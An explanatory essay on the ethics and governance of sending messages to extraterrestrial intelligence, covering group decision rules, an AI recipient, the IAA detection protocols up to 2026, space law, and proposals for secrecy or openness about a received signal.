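If e is 5%, the chance that at least one group sends is 5% with one group, 23% with 5, 64% with 20, and over 99% with 100. These are the chances of a mistaken transmission. A disaster would also require somebody to receive the message and respond badly.

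The decision rule matters a great deal. The table shows a hypothetical case with 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of making a mistake in either direction.

| Rule | Chance of sending when it is too dangerous | Chance of not sending when it is safe and worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may send | 64% | Practically zero |
| A majority must approve | About 1 in 2 billion | About 1 in 90 million |
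| Every group must approve | Practically zero | 64% |

The last row supports Shostak's fear that requiring agreement would block METI for ever. The 2015 statement called for a worldwide consensus. If that means unanimity, it replaces the mistake of sending a harmful message with the mistake of blocking a beneficial one. A majority vote largely avoids both mistakes.

The figures depend on the groups making their mistakes independently. In practice, they would read the same papers and might share a mistaken assumption. If all 20 always judged alike, the chance of a mistake would be 5% under any rule. The real figure if anyone may send is probably between 5% and 64%. A vote is also useful only if the voters have good reasons for their opinions, and nobody has much evidence on this subject.

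A group can allow for the curse without a vote. If 20 groups make unbiased estimates of the value of transmitting, with normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be almost two standard deviations too high. A group that alone wants to transmit should therefore suspect that its error is the largest, and should ask what evidence the others have. It need not always give way, since it may have evidence that the others lack.

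Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* discusses an article by the journalist Steven Johnson, who proposes that societies define a special class of decisions that could create a risk of extinction. METI would be an easy case to start with, because it has few participants and little money at stake. It would also be an odd case, because its danger is much less certain than that of nuclear or biological weapons.

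### If the receiver is a machine

Both sides developed most of their arguments with living aliens in mind. Some of the arguments change if the message reaches an artificial intelligence.

The case for expecting restraint is weaker for a machine, because it could outlive makers who destroyed themselves. Gertz asks whether its makers would have programmed it to be altruistic, and whether it would have passed that altruism on to its rapidly changing descendants. People have not yet found a reliable way to do even the first with today's AI systems.

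Some reasons for fear also become weaker, since a designed machine need not have inherited a hatred like that of Barkow's hostile species. But it might see our AI as a future rival, and a message containing one of our models would show it how advanced our AI is.

Vakoch's argument about understanding is stronger if the recipient is a machine, because a machine could compare our message with everything it had ever received and try billions of interpretations. It could also wait thousands of years for our next message, but these abilities would be just as useful to a hostile machine.

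An AI civilisation might also have fewer independent decision-makers. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman note that an alien population could be as divided as humanity, with different ethical views and abilities. One faction might attack us and another might protect us. A civilisation of copies of a single program could be much more uniform, so a single judgement would determine how all of it treated us.

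A machine would therefore be more likely to understand our message, but we would have less basis for predicting what it would do.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Neither side has changed its position much since 2015. Hawking died in 2018 and Zaitsev in 2021. Vakoch, Brin and Gertz are not publicly known to have changed their positions in 2025 or 2026. Vidal and colleagues raised the problem of consent again in May 2026 and noted that no policy limits METI.

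The practical situation has changed more than the arguments. Arecibo, the transmitter that Vakoch and Shostak wanted to use, no longer exists. Breakthrough Listen has searched for a decade without detecting anyone. Shostak expected a detection within twenty years, and about half of that time has passed.

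## The international rules on disclosing and answering a signal

If a search ever detects a signal from another civilisation, the people running it will have to decide whom to tell, how much to publish and whether to answer. The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an independent organisation of experts from space agencies, universities and industry, has offered guidance on these decisions since 1989. The guidance is voluntary, and almost none of it concerns messages that people send before detecting another civilisation.

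### The texts of 1989, 1995 and 2010

The first text was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Under it, discoverers should rule out natural and human sources, let the other parties to the Declaration check the evidence, and inform their national authorities. If the evidence seems credible, they should tell astronomers worldwide, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the public. Nobody should reply before "appropriate international consultations". A separate agreement would set the procedure for those consultations.

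The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed that the UN General Assembly consider deciding whether to send a message and what it should contain, with advice from the UN's space committee. The draft covered first messages as well as replies, and the public would be able to read a message before anyone sent it. States were not to send anything before consultations or cooperate with anyone who ignored the principles. The ban on cooperation would also have affected private groups, since many large dishes belong to governments or depend on their money. But the UN only filed the proposal in 2000. Bilder (2020), in *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, noted that individual scientists and institutions still had no opportunity to endorse the draft.

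In 2010 the IAA's SETI group replaced the 1989 text with a shorter one, which the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* reproduces. Signatories of the 2010 text promised not to reply without the "guidance and consent" of a representative international body. The new text omits the earlier instruction for discoverers to inform their national authorities.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Rule on replying | Rule on messages before a detection |
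|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 Declaration | Institutions and individuals that join it | Hold international consultations first | None |
| 1995 draft | States | Hold international consultations first | The same |
| 2010 revision | Signatories | Obtain the consent of a representative body | None |
| 2026 update | Everyone who takes part in SETI | Await the outcome of consultations | None; a footnote excludes them |

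### What the 2026 Declaration asks of discoverers

The IAA's current text is its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026. It applies to any technosignature, meaning observable evidence of technology, such as a radio signal, a laser flash or an artefact. It does not apply to signs of simple life or to unexplained objects in Earth's atmosphere.

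Discoverers should first try to verify the evidence using different instruments at several observatories run by more than one organisation. They need not disclose these checks until they have confirmed the discovery, although they may have to speak earlier to dispel rumours. If a candidate they have reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should promptly announce that.

Once the investigators agree that the evidence is credible, the discoverers should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. A peer-reviewed report should include the data, the analysis and any information found in the signal. Peer review often takes months, and the text does not specify whether the announcement must wait for it.

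Observatories should keep monitoring the source. Researchers should store the data in at least two repositories in different parts of the world, with records that nobody can alter unnoticed. They should also share their analysis code. If the evidence is a radio signal, they should seek international agreement to keep its frequency free of human transmissions.

For the last stage, the Declaration tells researchers to cooperate with consultations held through the UN and other representative bodies. It says "no reply should be sent" until those consultations produce an outcome.

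Under the new provisions, discoverers may decline to deal with the media, and their institutions should protect them. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) explained in a press release that scientists might face harassment or have their private details published, and that deepfakes and automated misinformation could spread false claims.

### How the IAA settled the reply clause

A task group began revising the text in 2022. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 15% of the IAA's SETI Committee commented on a draft in spring 2025. In August the group invited comments from more than 350 people, including space lawyers and early-career researchers, and received 30 responses. Of the 27 people who rated the draft, more than 70% gave it at least 8 out of 10.

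The IAA said in its press release that the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners, but fewer than one in ten of those invited in August replied, which is weak evidence that the whole field agrees. The committee then voted in December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning et al., 2026) reports a very high approval rate among voters but gives no figures. The IAA's trustees adopted the text after the vote.

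The reply clause in a draft from October 2024 was stricter than the 2010 wording, and the August 2025 draft included a milder alternative. The version of 25 September 2025 used the wording "no reply should be sent" while consultations continue, and the final text kept it.

This language is firm, but in one respect it is weaker than the 2010 rule. Signatories then needed a representative body's consent, whereas researchers now only have to wait for an outcome from the consultations. If the consultations ended in disagreement, somebody could argue that the wait was over. On the other hand, the new text has no list of signatories. The task group wanted the whole field to treat it as a shared responsibility, so a researcher cannot claim exemption by not having signed.

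Like the 1989 text, the 2026 Declaration leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement, which still exists only as the 1995 draft. If astronomers confirmed a signal tomorrow, they would know not to reply, but there would be no agreed procedure for reaching an international decision.

### Messages sent before any detection

A footnote to the reply clause excludes METI before a confirmed detection, so sending another message to Luyten's Star today would not breach the Declaration.

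Some news reports gave a different impression of the protocols. RIA Novosti's *Scientists Advised Not to Send Messages to Aliens Without Consulting the UN* (2026) reported a recommendation about messages in general, although the passage it quoted concerned only replies to a confirmed detection. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Immediately Inform the UN Secretary-General* (2026) said that scientists trying to contact other civilisations must follow the protocols. Curl's *Scientists Unveil New Rules for Announcing Alien Contact* (2026), in the New York Sun, reported a "strict" order not to reply, although the protocols are voluntary.

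The footnote also leaves a gap between finding a promising signal and confirming it, because the ban on replies applies only to confirmed detections. If news of a candidate signal leaked, anyone with a transmitter could answer it during the checks without breaching the Declaration.

Gertz (2016), in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, sees no logic in accepting consultation before a reply but not before a first message. There is some logic in it, because a message to an untested star probably reaches nobody, while a reply goes to a place where somebody may well be listening. The reply therefore carries a much greater chance of both benefit and harm. But the 2015 statement was based on the objection that a small group should not act for everyone, and that objection still applies to first messages.

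### The law that does apply

No binding international agreement deals specifically with SETI or METI. Bilder, an international lawyer, describes the IAA's texts as soft law at best, meaning principles that influence behaviour but have no legal force.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the nearest thing to a binding rule. Article I protects scientific investigation in space, and Article XI commits states to inform the UN and the public about their space activities as far as feasible. Article IX requires international consultations before some potentially harmful activities. Gertz argues that Article IX already prohibits METI without consultation, since even METI's supporters admit it carries some risk.

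That reading is much broader than the text of Article IX, which requires consultation when a state has reason to believe that an activity in outer space would harmfully interfere with other states' space activities, not whenever an activity might harm the Earth. Gertz concedes that the treaty does not explicitly address transmissions from the ground and sets no penalties. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and scattered thousands of pieces of debris, other countries condemned it but did nothing more. American courts might also refuse to let private citizens sue under the treaty.

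The Moon Agreement of 1979 imposes a stronger duty to disclose discoveries, but the United States, Russia and China have not ratified it. States that have ratified it must report anything they find in space that could endanger people, and any indication of organic life. Gertz points out that this duty covers only the Solar System and might not cover an artificial intelligence. A machine that seemed harmless would be neither organic nor a known danger.

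A sender is most likely to encounter the rules on radio licensing. Governments coordinate the use of frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and national regulators license transmitters. These rules are meant to stop transmitters from interfering with each other, so a sender who caused no interference could comply fully. The union's radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequency of visible light, so they don't cover messages sent by laser.

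### What a binding rule on transmission would need

A binding rule would need a definition of METI, someone with authority to approve or refuse messages, and penalties. Gertz proposes limiting signals to other stars to the strength of a television broadcast. He would base the definition on this limit and have a committee reporting to the UN Security Council oversee the rule. It is unclear whether this definition would cover the *Blue Danube* transmission of 2025, which was aimed at a spacecraft but continued beyond it.

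The most ambitious option is to amend the Outer Space Treaty. A majority of its parties would have to accept the amendment, and it would bind only those that did. Gertz also suggests a smaller treaty among the few countries with powerful transmitters, national laws with criminal penalties, or rules made by the agencies that license and fund observatories. Agency rules would be the quickest. A sender usually needs a large dish and people to run it, and Gertz doubts that a director and staff would take part in an illegal transmission.

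Bilder thinks a treaty is premature because contact seems remote, few countries are involved, and a treaty that few ratified could weaken the existing principles. He prefers a non-binding General Assembly resolution, which could provide a basis for national laws. The UN has shown little interest so far. It briefly considered messages to other civilisations in 1977 and commissioned a document on them, but did not pursue the subject.

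Bilder also expects responsible researchers to follow the voluntary principles. That is plausible for replies because, according to Gertz, even METI's supporters generally accept the rule on replying. It is much less plausible for first messages, because responsible researchers disagree about whether to send any. A voluntary rule restrains only people who accept it, and METI's supporters have not accepted one for first messages.

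### Turchin's case for secrecy

If a signal carried a harmful program, publishing it in full would give that program to everyone. Turchin therefore proposed several additions to the protocol in 2018:

- Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees should know where the signal comes from.
- Nobody should publish the full content or store it on a computer connected to the internet.
- Nobody should follow instructions in a message, build a machine it describes or run a program it contains.
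- If a message proves dangerous, governments should ban people from downloading it or owning the equipment to do so, and a satellite should jam the signal.

The 2026 Declaration contains none of these, and the first two contradict it. Discoverers are supposed to publish the content, and other observatories need the position to check the signal. Jamming conflicts with the request to keep the frequency clear. The rule against running programs doesn't conflict with the Declaration, because researchers could publish a message and still agree not to run it.

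As a compromise, Gertz proposes that discoverers announce a signal but keep its position secret until the world has decided whether to reply. A committee under the Security Council would hold the data and divide up the work, so that linguists could study the message without learning where it came from. His main aim is to prevent unauthorised replies, but withholding the position would also make it harder for others to record the message.

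### Whether a state could monopolise contact

A signal could also cause conflict even if it contained nothing dangerous. Wisian and Traphagan (2020), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has largely overlooked this risk. They start from realpolitik, the view that states pursue power and yield only to greater power. A government might believe that an older civilisation's science would let it dominate the world, and try to control all communication with that civilisation. Its rivals might then fight to prevent this. This could happen even if a monopoly was impossible, as long as governments believed it was possible. Wisian and Traphagan therefore want observatories to learn from the security of nuclear plants and biological weapons laboratories, and to protect scientists and their families.

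Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that this danger requires a signal that comes from a nearby star and is strong enough to carry a lot of information, yet too weak for any but the largest telescopes to detect. The signal would also have to contain science that we had not discovered but could use almost at once. Medieval scholars could not have built a nuclear weapon from a translated textbook, because they lacked the physics and engineering it assumed.

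The long wait for replies would also make a monopoly harder to keep. A question to the nearest star would take more than eight years to answer, and most SETI targets are at least 200 light years away, so rivals could build their own equipment before the conversation got far. Wright and colleagues add that a state might prefer the prestige of announcing the discovery, and that fortified observatories would make outsiders suspect a secret even if there was none. They recommend publishing raw data as soon as possible and explaining to officials why a monopoly would fail. As a precedent, they cite the international fusion project ITER, whose members include the United States and China and share its results by treaty.

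The reply is convincing about a conversation but less so about a single long message, which people could use without waiting for an answer. Wright and colleagues accept that advanced AI might be an exception to their argument about unusable science. A finished program would be a clear exception, because people can run software they don't understand. Several countries and companies already have the data centres to run one, whereas the medieval scholars had no reactor.

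### Garrett's case for openness

Garrett's *Beyond the Beacon*, from October 2026, considers a message with usable content. Garrett chairs the IAA's SETI Committee and led the group that wrote the 2026 text. He argues that states would compete to be the first to decode and apply the message, even if all of them could receive it. Large companies could compete too. They have computing power, AI and in some cases their own ground stations, and they have no obligation to disclose what they find. Even the organisers of *A Sign in Space*, which used a mock alien message, took steps against commercial exploitation.

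A race to decode a signal would reward speed over accuracy. AI systems trained on human languages and images might produce a fluent translation that reflected their training more than the signal. Competitors would also have reason to hide their methods, so nobody could check the result. Garrett adds that nobody can recall published content once people have copied it, and that researchers may have to decide whether to publish before they understand the content's value or the harm it could do.

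He still wants openness to be the default. Independent access to the data lets scientists detect interference, faulty equipment and wishful interpretation. No protocol can make a state or company publish what it knows, but others could check its claims against an open scientific record. If only a few people had the original message, the public could not tell a genuine translation from an invented one.

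Garrett also doubts that researchers would know in time that there was something to hide. They might first detect a plain tone, then notice structure in a fainter part of the signal, and only much later extract any content. By then, other observatories would probably have the data or know how to get them. He therefore suggests that confirming a signal and handling its content be treated as separate decisions, and asks the field to prepare guidance on handling content. At the 2026 International Astronautical Congress in Türkiye, researchers presented draft guidelines on public communication and on scientists' safety.

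Garrett's argument that secrecy is riskier than disclosure is strong where the danger is a false translation or a company that keeps a discovery to itself. It is less complete for the danger that worries Turchin, because Garrett does not weigh the risk of a program that could destroy the civilisation that ran it. If such a program were likely and secrecy could contain it, there would be a powerful reason to wait, because publication cannot be undone.

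### Whether secrecy could work

A signal would first have to be kept secret during verification, which requires several observatories. If 50 people knew the position of its source and each had an independent 2% chance per year of revealing it, the chance of a leak would be 64% in the first year and 95% within three years. The real chances could be higher or lower, but news of the candidate signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri reached the press while the team was still analysing it.

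After a leak, other people could record the signal with much less equipment than the discoverers needed to find it. A search needs a telescope that covers many frequencies and much of the sky, but recording a known signal takes only a narrow-band receiver and a dish that can follow one source. Wright and colleagues estimate that this equipment would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, and note that many dishes now used for satellites would be suitable. Turchin says that private dishes 1 to 3 metres across might be enough for a strong signal.

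A weak signal would be easier to keep from others. A 3-metre dish collects about 1,100 times less power than a 100-metre telescope. If the large telescope could only just read a message, the small dish would need at least 1,100 repetitions to average out the noise. For a 300-kilobyte program sent at 100 bits a second, receiving them would take about ten months, and much longer if the receiver could not combine the repetitions perfectly. A state with its own large telescope would not have this delay.

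| What people have found | Who else could obtain the content | What secrecy could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A strong signal that repeats | Anyone with a modest dish | Very little after the position leaks |
| A weak signal that repeats | Owners of large telescopes or many small dishes | A delay, mainly for private individuals |
| A signal that one telescope recorded once | Nobody without a copy | Lasting control, but no independent confirmation |
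| An artefact in one group's possession | Nobody without access to it | Control for as long as the group can guard it |

In Turchin's scenario, secrecy would be particularly difficult because the beacon beside the message would show everyone where to look. Jamming the signal would not keep it secret, since one satellite could cover only the side of the Earth facing it, and its noise would reveal which frequency to record.

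A ban on running received programs is more promising, and the IAA could add one to its guidelines without giving up openness. The guidelines would not bind governments or companies, so the ban would need the support of national laws. If a program required a data centre, regulators would have to supervise only a few dozen operators, which is far easier than controlling every radio dish on Earth. If it could run on a home computer, the ban would be almost impossible to enforce once the signal was published. In that case, researchers would have to recognise the danger while still verifying the signal, before the Declaration requires them to disclose anything.
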